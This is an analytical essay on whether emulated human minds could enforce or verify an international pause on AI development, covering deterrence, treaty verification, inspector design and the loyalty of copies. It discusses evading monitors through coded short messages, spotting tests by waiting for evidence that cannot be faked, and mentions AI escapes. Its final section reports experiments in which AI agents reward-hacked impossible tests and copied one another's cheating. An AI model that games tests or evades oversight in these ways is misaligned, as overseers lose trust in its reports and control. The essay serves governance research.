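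Other states might attack before the force is ready. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of an AGI race. If governments believe that AGI will give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, they have a reason to attack before the rival has it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. The builders of an emulated world police could hardly make that promise, because the force's purpose would be to overrule other governments. They could promise to overrule them only on AI, but nobody could hold them to that once the force existed.

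### States that threaten each other's projects

Some writers hope that states could restrain one another without a world police. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, because the rival or its uncontrolled AI might otherwise dominate everybody. The rival would make the same threat in return. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think this deterrence is already beginning, and that states could make it more stable by discussing what would provoke an attack, escalating in small steps and allowing some inspection.

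MIRI's essay assesses the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds most of them in doubt. The proposal most clearly forbids fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI considers this far too late to react, and hard to recognise from abroad because companies hand over research to AI gradually. If sabotage only delays a project, the threat also looks small compared with the prize of controlling the world. To deter rivals, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring it closer to war. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because inspectors could count the chips.

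Wildeford and Delaney had other doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two were probably only months apart in AI. They also pointed out that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state disrupts its rival's project because it fears the project, and the fear of disruption can deter the rival even if it could not prove who was responsible. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also do not think deterrence requires a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how devastating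 it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. They add that the danger of war comes from the attempt to build superintelligence, and would exist even if the resulting threats had no name.

Hendrycks and Khoja have more trouble with an objection they quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation. The objection is that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. They answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and that if it carried on regardless, others could justifiably consider "sober next steps". That may well deter it, but the deterrent is then the threat of a wider conflict, which a contest limited to sabotage was supposed to avoid.

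Delaney later put numbers on the argument, again with China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The length of the resulting delay would be uncertain, and Delaney thinks verification would be crucial to whether it lasted for years.

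Emulations could make this balance better or worse, depending on who had them. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the balance is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. If one country had thousands of fast emulated analysts and hackers, it could attack its rival's projects while protecting its own, which would give the rival a reason to act while it still could. If both countries had them, the balance might return, but each would be using its emulations to guard itself, not to enforce a global pause.

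### A force that does not fear destruction

Deterrence also depends on how much each side minds being hit. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by self-concerned individuals and the other by superorganisms, whose members will die for shared aims. Either power could completely destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. This would be a disaster for the self-concerned individuals, who would each face a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganisms would find it no worse than the deletion and replacement they go through every day, and would capture or build new hardware and start more copies.

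A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes it possible to see how much difference this attitude makes. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of acting at all. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

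If *π* is 0.1, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, in arbitrary units, the prize must be worth more than 910. If the attacker regards the same retaliation as a loss of 1, the threshold falls to 19. Nuclear deterrence has relied on *D* being enormous for everybody, but it would be much smaller for a superorganism.

This would help an enforcer, because MIRI's conditions include a credible will to carry out the threat. A government that might lose its cities finds it hard to convince anybody that it would bomb a nuclear power over a data centre. A superorganism would be easier to believe. But rivals who believed the threat could conclude that it was not safe to wait for an attack, which would give them a strong reason to strike while the force was small and had few data centres.

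Shulman's example also understates how hard the losses would be to replace. If the first strike completely destroyed the enemy, there might be little hardware left to capture. Growing back from a tenth of the original stock of chips would take two to two and a half years, even at the recent worldwide growth rate of 2.5 to 3 times a year. That regrowth would also require the chip factories to survive, and an enemy that knew it was fighting copies would target them.

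Most importantly, the example leaves out biological humans. Any emulations that enforced a pause soon after their invention would share a country with millions of humans who could not be restored from a saved state. *D* would be as large as ever for these humans, and they would control the power stations. An enemy could therefore still deter the emulations by threatening the humans, unless the emulations had stopped caring what happened to the humans or had made sure that the humans could no longer turn them off.

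## Would they add anything to a pause agreed and verified by states?

Emulations would need at least one state's consent just to keep their computers running. Their job might be easier if the major states had already agreed to a pause and wanted help verifying compliance. Several groups have worked out how states could do this with human inspectors, sensors and intelligence agencies. Emulated inspectors would be worth having only if they could solve a problem that those plans don't.

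### A treaty built around chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the most complete draft. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban anyone from using more than 10^24 operations in total to train an AI system. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

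Inspectors cannot tell how many operations a computer has done by looking at it, so the draft also controls chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so owners of smaller groups could break the rule only very slowly. Governments would have to register larger groups sooner, because their owners could break it faster.

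| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls at about when a run begun on the first day would cross the limit. The biggest data centres could cross it within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where these centres are, and inspectors would visit them on the first day. After that, governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is possible because very few companies make the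 most advanced chips and only one makes the machines that print their finest features.

Chip limits would not work for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore also bans research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum abroad.

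A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Penalties would start with closer monitoring, the loss of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project, and the others would have promised in advance not to treat this as aggression.

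The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less strict. Axios reports that companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI.

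Rodriguez and Cox summarise the case that states could verify an agreement to pause AI development. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

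That last argument works for a slowdown but not for a complete halt. If the world has the equivalent of 30 to 50 million H100s at the end of 2026, the 1 percent outside large data centres comes to between 300,000 and 500,000. Under Plan A, anyone who secretly gathered some of these chips would still be behind open projects with far more. During a halt, the open projects would stop, so even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them. A thousand chips could cross MIRI's limit in 12 days. A stricter pause therefore needs inspectors who are better at finding small projects.

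### Checking a computer without learning its secrets

Once inspectors find a data centre, they have to work out what its chips are doing, even though the owner may want to keep the code, data and finished model secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one side that the other was following the rules without either revealing its most important secrets. A scheme that is reasonable for less sensitive data, such as road traffic statistics, might be useless for state secrets.

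In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked what states could verify under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties might have to cover military and intelligence computers. They concluded that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres. They would also need a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests on secret material without exposing it.

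The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating on its own. Three are technical: security features that make AI chips record their own work, taps that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation. A determined government could probably get around the technical layers until engineers had done much more work on them, and that work has had little funding. One leading technical approach received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

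Scher and colleagues nevertheless think that their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. They are more optimistic partly because they accept more intrusion. Their inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, and owners would have to switch off any whose use the inspectors could not verify, whereas Harack and colleagues want methods that a government could tolerate even in its most secret buildings. A pause could probably begin with the cruder methods while engineers developed the less intrusive ones. If that took five years, the less intrusive methods would be ready long before human emulations, since even davidad's plan with unlimited funding takes about 15 years.

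### Shulman's joint teams

Shulman's 2010 scheme for two distrustful states is meant to solve the same secrecy problem. In his example, copies of a trusted emulation staff each state's government, and each state has its own emulation. To police a treaty on dangerous technology, the states form monitoring teams with copies from both sides. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects the minds from tampering, and all its members can examine the sights and sounds that reach them. Each member has its own way of alerting the outside world to a violation. Everybody can read the team's messages to the outside, which must be short to make secret codes difficult. Operators regularly reset the whole team to its saved states. Shulman argues that a country could then let foreign monitors in without fearing that they would use what they learned to attack it, except as punishment for breaking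 the treaty.

He wanted these teams to test every citizen in the world, but inspecting data centres would be a more modest use. The scheme combines several protections that depend on different things.

Mixed teams protect each state from false reports by the other. The United States would not have to trust a Chinese emulation's report that a site was complying, because an American emulation would have seen the same evidence. A country with no emulations of its own would benefit less, since it would have to borrow an inspector from somebody else. Mixed teams also cannot help if the evidence is false. If the host shows the team a recording of an idle data centre, both states' emulations will honestly report that the centre is idle.

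Publishing the program lets both sides look for hidden instructions in the software that houses the team. But the uploads themselves would be far too large and tangled for a host to rule out secret orders by reading them, so the host would have to rely on controlling what the foreign minds could do and send out.

Short messages protect large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose the team has to send one of four standard messages, such as "no violation found" or "we need to see more", at a fixed time each day. Each message carries at most two bits, so smuggling out a one-terabyte AI model would take about 11 billion years. But 36 bits can specify any place on Earth to within about 100 metres, so a spy on the team could reveal the location of a secret base in 18 days. The spy would have to send a strange series of alarms, and because the messages are public, the host would have a good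 chance of noticing.

Resetting the team keeps its members from accumulating secrets that they could later find a way to pass on. They would also forget what they had learned about the site, but they could leave notes for their successors inside the sealed system, as long as nobody could take the notes out.

A host that stole a copy of the foreign inspector could also use resets against it. Its agents could show the copy a fake data centre, find out what made it suspicious, reset it and try again until the deception worked. They could then use the same deception on the real inspector. Human inspectors can be bribed or fooled, but nobody can practise on one repeatedly without the inspector remembering. This is probably the most serious weakness that emulated inspectors would have and human ones would not.

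### The machine that houses the team

All these protections depend on the team running on hardware that both sides trust. If the host state owned the machines, it might copy the inspectors or falsify what they saw. If the visiting state owned the machines, the host would worry about hidden transmitters and storage devices.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a "trusted cluster" that would suit Shulman's teams. The verifying state would supply, guard and operate the chips. The state under inspection would control the surrounding room, search people as they left, block radio waves and monitor all outgoing messages. The design is meant for small clusters that run tests, which are easier to examine than large ones. But if an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, each member of a joint team would take up about 1,000 H100s.

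Secure hardware also has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies. Governments could spend more on security than the makers of these commercial products, but the inspectors' hardware would have to withstand attacks by a state.

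If chips could be made secure enough for rival governments to run their inspectors on them, engineers could probably use the same techniques to make AI chips keep reliable records of their own work. Inspectors would then have much less to find out. But securing a few thousand chips is easier than replacing millions, so for some years states might well have a few trusted clusters and a great many untrusted AI chips. Something inside the trusted clusters would have to examine the code and data from the untrusted chips.

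The RAND paper compares three ways of doing this. Programmers could write fixed tests, but these would catch only the tricks the programmers had foreseen. Human auditors could invent new tests as they went along, but they would remember what they saw. The paper mentions isolating volunteers as a possible remedy. AI agents could also invent new tests, and their operators could wipe their memories afterwards. According to the paper, it was uncertain when agents would be capable and reliable enough.

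The best argument for using emulations in a treaty is that they would combine the human auditor's judgement with the AI agent's erasable memory, and each government would already know the character of the one it sent. But AI agents have become much better since the paper appeared in July 2025, and they need far less hardware than emulations would. Two governments could each bring their own agent into a trusted cluster, as Shulman's states each bring their own copies. After the escapes at OpenAI in 2026, a cautious government might still prefer an emulated person, if it had one.

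### Would a treaty run short of inspectors?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the agency's methods one by one for lessons that AI inspectors could use. The agency has only a few hundred inspectors for more than 700 declared facilities. As Scher and colleagues note, it relies heavily on equipment, including over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that keep nuclear material and equipment in place.

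An AI pause would need more people than that because, at least at first, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres. A supply of fifty million H100-equivalents would fill at most 5,000 data centres with 10,000 each. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at every site around the clock would take about ten people per site, or 50,000 altogether. The true figure would be lower, since many chips are in much larger data centres. Even 50,000 is not far above the roughly 40,000 people at the US National Security Agency, so two great powers could find and pay them.

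Emulated inspectors would cost far more than human ones. If each emulation required 10^18 operations per second, two inspectors at a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 2,000 chips of their own. Each emulation would cost about $16 million a year, while the five people needed to fill one post around the clock would cost about $1 million a year in total, assuming $200,000 per person.

The other jobs are smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them for a day four times a year would take about 90 full-time interviewers. The treaty allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If each took ten inspectors two weeks, one team of ten could do all 20 in a country in 40 weeks.

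### Getting through the door

Access would be much harder to get than staff. Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council. The first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and act on what they find. A government that blocked an inspection would also look guilty, but sending more inspectors would not overcome its refusal.

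The history of nuclear inspections also suggests that more inspectors would not have solved the worst problems. In the 1990s, Iraq failed to comply with United Nations inspectors, and the dispute ended in a bombing campaign in 1998. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Emulated inspectors who would remember nothing of a visit might get into some places that human inspectors could not. MIRI's draft allows less foreign access to data centres that matter for national security, because armies and intelligence agencies will want to keep visitors out. An intelligence agency might refuse to let a foreign officer walk around the building but admit a sealed team of emulations that could send only four messages and would keep no memories. But a pair of AI agents in a trusted cluster could offer the same assurance, so emulations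 would have an advantage only where governments were unwilling to rely on AI.

### Reading what finished models write

Emulations would be most useful for monitoring how existing AI systems are used. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for such use to matter much, but warned that monitoring it would become harder the longer states waited. AI companies now use their models to help build better ones, so a pause that began in 2027 would have to deal with the problem immediately.

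Someone would then have to look at what the permitted models were doing and decide whether it amounted to AI research. Emulations are suited to this work because the evidence is already on computers and much of the task is reading and judging, but there would be too much for them to read. A server with eight H100s can produce hundreds of words a second for its users, while an emulation running on 1,000 H100s at normal speed would read about four. AI systems would have to do nearly all the reading and refer the doubtful cases to emulations. Human experts could judge those cases too, unless there were a great many or the material was too secret to show them.

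### When nobody is left to talk

Treaty planners also rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper warns that whistleblower programmes and interviews will become less effective as AI takes over the work and projects need fewer people.

Emulations could have the same effect. A government that wanted to cheat could staff its secret project with copies of one loyal person, who would share that person's aims and might accept a reset after every shift. They would be much less likely to talk than a thousand ordinary employees with families, grievances and consciences. If both sides had emulations, the cheats might gain more from them than the inspectors would.

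Reliable lie detectors would help against human accomplices. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, Plan A forecasts that such detectors will work on both people and AI systems. The RAND paper says they would make interviews much stronger evidence, but it does not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

### Political will in late 2026

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Supporters of Plan A are only a little more hopeful, and Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

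Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None has become law. They could give the United States some of the powers it would need to keep a treaty, but the president would still have to be willing to negotiate one. On November 19, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" ("Trump warns against robust regulations", Bloomberg, November 2026).

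Also in November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it harder to assume that China would dismiss a pause, though it does not commit the government to one. China and the United States also have an official dialogue on AI, and the American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the United States use it to prepare verification measures.

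Better inspectors could increase political will somewhat. Harack and colleagues note that new ways to verify missiles gave negotiators more options near the end of the Cold War and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors who could not carry away secrets might likewise win over a government that wanted a pause but feared spies, though they would not persuade one that would rather win the race.

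A pause might also prevent anyone from building emulated inspectors. MIRI's draft treaty allows restrictions on research that maps the brain's connections if that research seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Emulation researchers would then need an exemption from the treaty to build the inspectors meant to help enforce it.

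## Would copied minds keep to their mandate?

Two rival governments could share a team of emulated inspectors only if each could rely on its own emulation to stay loyal through thousands of copies and years of service. Human organisations guard against disloyalty by screening, rotating and dismissing people. Operators of emulations could also find one trustworthy person, save that person's mind, and never let a copy run long enough to change. This would be harder for an enforcer than for an ordinary employer, because an enforcer's officers have to learn on the job and its opponents will look for any fault that all the copies share.

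### Shulman's saved-state method

The method begins with choosing a person to copy. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine ability and good values with an unusual attitude to their own survival, because most of their copies will not last long. He thinks such people already exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody who agrees may regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

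Next, the operators test copies in staged situations. They might offer a copy a bribe, watch its response, then restart it and change one detail of the offer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how far such testing could go. The paper is about AGI-run institutions that could keep the same goals for millions of years, but much of its discussion also applies to emulations. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of one person, with some copies under stress or simulated drugs, and let other copies live for years in different surroundings. If an emulation costs $16 million per subjective year to run, ten thousand one-hour interviews would cost about $18 million. Observing one copy for a subjective century would cost $1.6 billion and take just over five weeks at 1,000 times human speed.

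The operators also inspect the running software. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using programs trained to recognise from a copy's brain activity what it is feeling and thinking about, and whether it is lying. This may be the least dependable step, since people could build an emulation without understanding how its brain produces thought.

Finally, the operators save the state that passed, start a fresh copy for each task and delete that copy soon afterwards. Shulman has in mind tasks of less than an hour. For a longer job, one copy would learn the background, and the operators would save it and start the short-lived workers from it. Hanson calls such temporary copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy. Police spurs could search private records and report only the crimes they found, because their memories of everything else would be deleted with them.

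Tests would be more effective if emulations couldn't tell them from reality. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations of this kind, so an officer with an extraordinary chance to abuse its position would suspect a test and behave well. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a disloyal mind could wait for evidence the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anybody to factorise. Control over the world's data centres might also be hard to fake for long, because an officer could check thousands of details against one another over several months.

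### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, disputed Shulman's view of both the costs and the benefits of shared values. He thought Shulman treated a mind's values as a small file that an organisation could install everywhere for almost nothing. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change as well, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. Hanson saw the same pattern in biology, where values agree more closely within one brain than within a family or species, and in human organisations, where they agree more closely within a firm than within a nation. These comparisons are weaker evidence about emulations, because firms have never been able to copy their employees.

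Frequent resets would keep the copies' values the same, but Hanson thought they would greatly reduce innovation. If every worker is a brief copy of one central mind, what the workers discover about how to do their jobs disappears with them. If the operators let copies specialise instead, one might become expert in chip design and another in interviewing suspects, and there may be no way to merge the two into a mind with both skills. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson later estimated that using brief copies, which he called spurs, would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nothing would be learned from their tasks.

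He also doubted that operators could make people more loyal without losing something else. Genes and culture have long adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably make them somewhat less mentally agile.

Hanson's last argument was that property, contracts and trade already achieve most of what shared values are supposed to achieve. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and applying that law among copies of the same person would take little extra effort. Hanson accepted that identical workers would coordinate a bit better, so organisations might grow somewhat larger than today's. But he saw "no coordinate-by-values free lunch",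 and no reason to expect a superorganism the size of a civilisation.

Hanson's argument is good when applied to an economy, where courts can punish anybody who breaks a contract. It also works fairly well for treaty inspectors, whose governments can cut off their power. But nobody could enforce the contract of a force able to overrule every government. Such a force would have to rely on shared values much more than Hanson's firms do, so it would face most of the drawbacks he describes.

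### Opponents who remember

Suppose a smuggling network has 1,000 ideas for deceiving an inspector, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If the smugglers can survive the failures, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. A human inspector who later discovered the trick would remember it. A copy started fresh each day would not know about it unless earlier copies had left a warning, and a copy that the smugglers had already won over could leave a note saying that a certain warehouse was harmless.

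Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution cannot act competently if it constantly resets everybody. They suggest that experienced minds should do the work while fresher copies check it. For example, one officer might monitor a laboratory for a subjective year but need the approval of fresh copies to order a raid or close the case. For a difficult decision, the operators could start several copies from the original saved state, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss it. If the verdict depended on the order, they would know not to trust it.

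The fresh copies would still depend on summaries. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the reviewers should overrule an experienced officer only when they are very sure. That caution would also let an officer with slightly corrupted judgement make many bad decisions without being overruled.

The paper's other safeguard is to keep the institution's minds away from any information or argument that systematically unsettles them. An enforcer cannot do this, because the people it investigates decide much of what it sees. A laboratory could fill its files with the best available arguments that the pause is unjust, and some of them might be right.

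### Drift over subjective centuries

Minds that keep their experience can also drift from their original values. Finnveden and colleagues list age, physical condition, social pressure, new information and new arguments among the reasons people's goals change. Operators could spare an emulation hunger and perhaps ageing, but an emulated officer with colleagues and cases would still face the rest.

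In a 2025 online discussion of uploading, one participant argued that a person's values change noticeably in ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge from its original. Someone replied that people usually endorse the ways they have changed, and that adults change much less than children. A sceptic answered that people approve of their present values because those are the values they judge by, and that after a few hundred years a person might become someone their earlier self would find horrifying.

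An enforcer should be judged by whether it keeps enforcing the pause, not by whether it endorses the changes in its own views. An inspector might conclude after long and honest thought that the pause was a mistake, and be glad to have changed its mind, but the governments that sent it could no longer rely on it to enforce the pause.

Nobody has lived for 400 years, so nobody knows how far a mind would drift in that time. If its values changed in small, random steps, their distance from the starting point would grow with the square root of time, so they would drift about 4.5 times as far in 400 years as in 20. If something pushed them steadily in one direction, such as growing contempt for suspects or resentment of confinement, they would drift 20 times as far in 400 years as in 20.

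The speed-up matters less than it seems, because operators can stop a mind while it waits. An investigation that requires 90 days of thought ages the officer by 90 days at any speed. Permanent staff pose a greater danger, especially planners who always have something to think about. At 1,000 times human speed, a planner who never stopped would live through 10,000 years during a ten-year pause. If operators kept saving new states to preserve the planner's experience, the drift would accumulate as if one mind had lived the whole time.

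Some changes would be deliberate. Shulman warned that competition could force emulations to adopt any alteration that made them more productive, even if it increased the risk of insanity or changed their values. He expected most experiments that imitated drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, though a few might help. A similar worry in the 2025 discussion was that a company using only faithful uploads would have to compete with one that built minds with vastly larger working memories. One answer was that regulators could ban the second company's minds, but in this proposal the uploads are supposed to enforce that ban. The uploads would have little reason to alter themselves while the pause held, but if a covert project got ahead of them, they would have a very strong reason to do so and hardly any time to test the result.

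### One flaw in every copy

Suppose three inspectors must all approve a data centre, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being corrupt. If their corruption is independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is 1 in a million. If they are copies that would share any flaw, the chance is 1 in 100.

Even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the protection. Let *s* be the probability that the three are all corrupt or all honest together, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. The chance that all three are corrupt is then

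*s* × 0.01 + (1 − *s*) × 0.01³

If *s* is only 1 percent, the result is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than with full independence.

Uniform copies do have one advantage, which shows up in the last column below.

| Three inspectors | All three corrupt | At least two corrupt | At least one corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same flaw | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Independent minds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 34 |

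Using different people nearly triples the chance that somebody on the team is corrupt. With 100 independent minds, that chance is 63 percent. This matters if one inspector can do great harm alone, for example by leaking a dangerous AI model seized in a raid. Operators could reduce the danger by requiring two out of three inspectors to agree on every important step, so one corrupt inspector couldn't act alone or block the others.

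Copies might also be too lenient with each other. Hanson expects emulations to trust their "clan" (all the copies of one original person) more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. He thinks nepotism within clans would be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and that suppressing it would take strong rules. An officer who caught its own copy taking a bribe would probably find the copy's excuses more convincing than a stranger's. But copies could also come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people care partly about their own happiness, so each copy would pursue its own.

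A few lineages, each copied from a different person and preferably chosen by different countries, look safer than one. They would cost more to select and test, and would disagree more often about what the rules meant. They would still be human, so the same flattery or intimidation might work on all of them.

### Whom to copy

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose that the first person uploaded be a volunteer aged 21 to 65 who is happy, compassionate, averse to conflict, and motivated more by concern for others than by power or tradition. They would exclude the project's staff and their relatives, as well as people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They advise against a popular election. After questionnaires and personality tests, shortlisted candidates would live with the researchers for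 as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could see what they were really like. If possible, the project would upload several people from different cultures. They also favour uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one emulation goes rogue.

These criteria seem better suited to choosing a scientific pioneer than a police officer. A person who dislikes conflict may be pleasant to live with but reluctant to shut down a laboratory where 1,000 people work. Months of shared meals would also be little evidence of how someone would use worldwide power.

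Turchin imagines a candidate who prepares for years by studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and who is "copy-positive", or content to have many copies that operators often restart. He would prefer a council of different minds to a single "AI-president", but he says one suitable person, run in many copies, might be enough. He lists failings such as abuse of power and fear of shutdown, and notes that people can become maniacal about almost anything. He says their lack of resources is the main limit on the damage they do, but a world enforcer would have far fewer limits.

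Turchin knows of nobody who fits his description, and warns that a person who looks ideal could be a psychopath. Strict selection can increase this risk. Suppose that 1 applicant in 100 is a skilled manipulator who passes the tests 90 percent of the time, while other applicants pass only 5 percent of the time because they admit to ordinary faults. About 15 percent of those who pass will be manipulators. The rewards Turchin suggests (immortality, some global power and eternal fame) might also attract more manipulators.

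Testing copies after the scan could expose some of these people, but by then the project would have spent a fortune and the scan would have killed the volunteer by destroying their brain. The operators would therefore be under great pressure to accept a doubtful result. Better tests would also help a would-be ruler find loyal copies.

### What groups of AI agents do

Nobody can yet observe a group of emulations, but researchers can test whether groups of copies of today's AI agents keep to a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and the rest on five other commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each was instructed not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain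 if it could not complete the task properly.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In another experiment, teams shared a record of their members' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating submissions, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated,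 compared with 2 percent of the others.

We probably can't infer much about emulated people from these percentages. The agents had no careers or reputations to lose, and the cheat they saw also showed them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. An emulated inspector would have a conscience formed over a lifetime, but also human motives such as greed and resentment. The tendency to copy cheating is more likely to carry over, since Vaid took the idea from research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. This is another reason to test emulations in groups, and operators should probably keep even rejected reports away from fresh copies.

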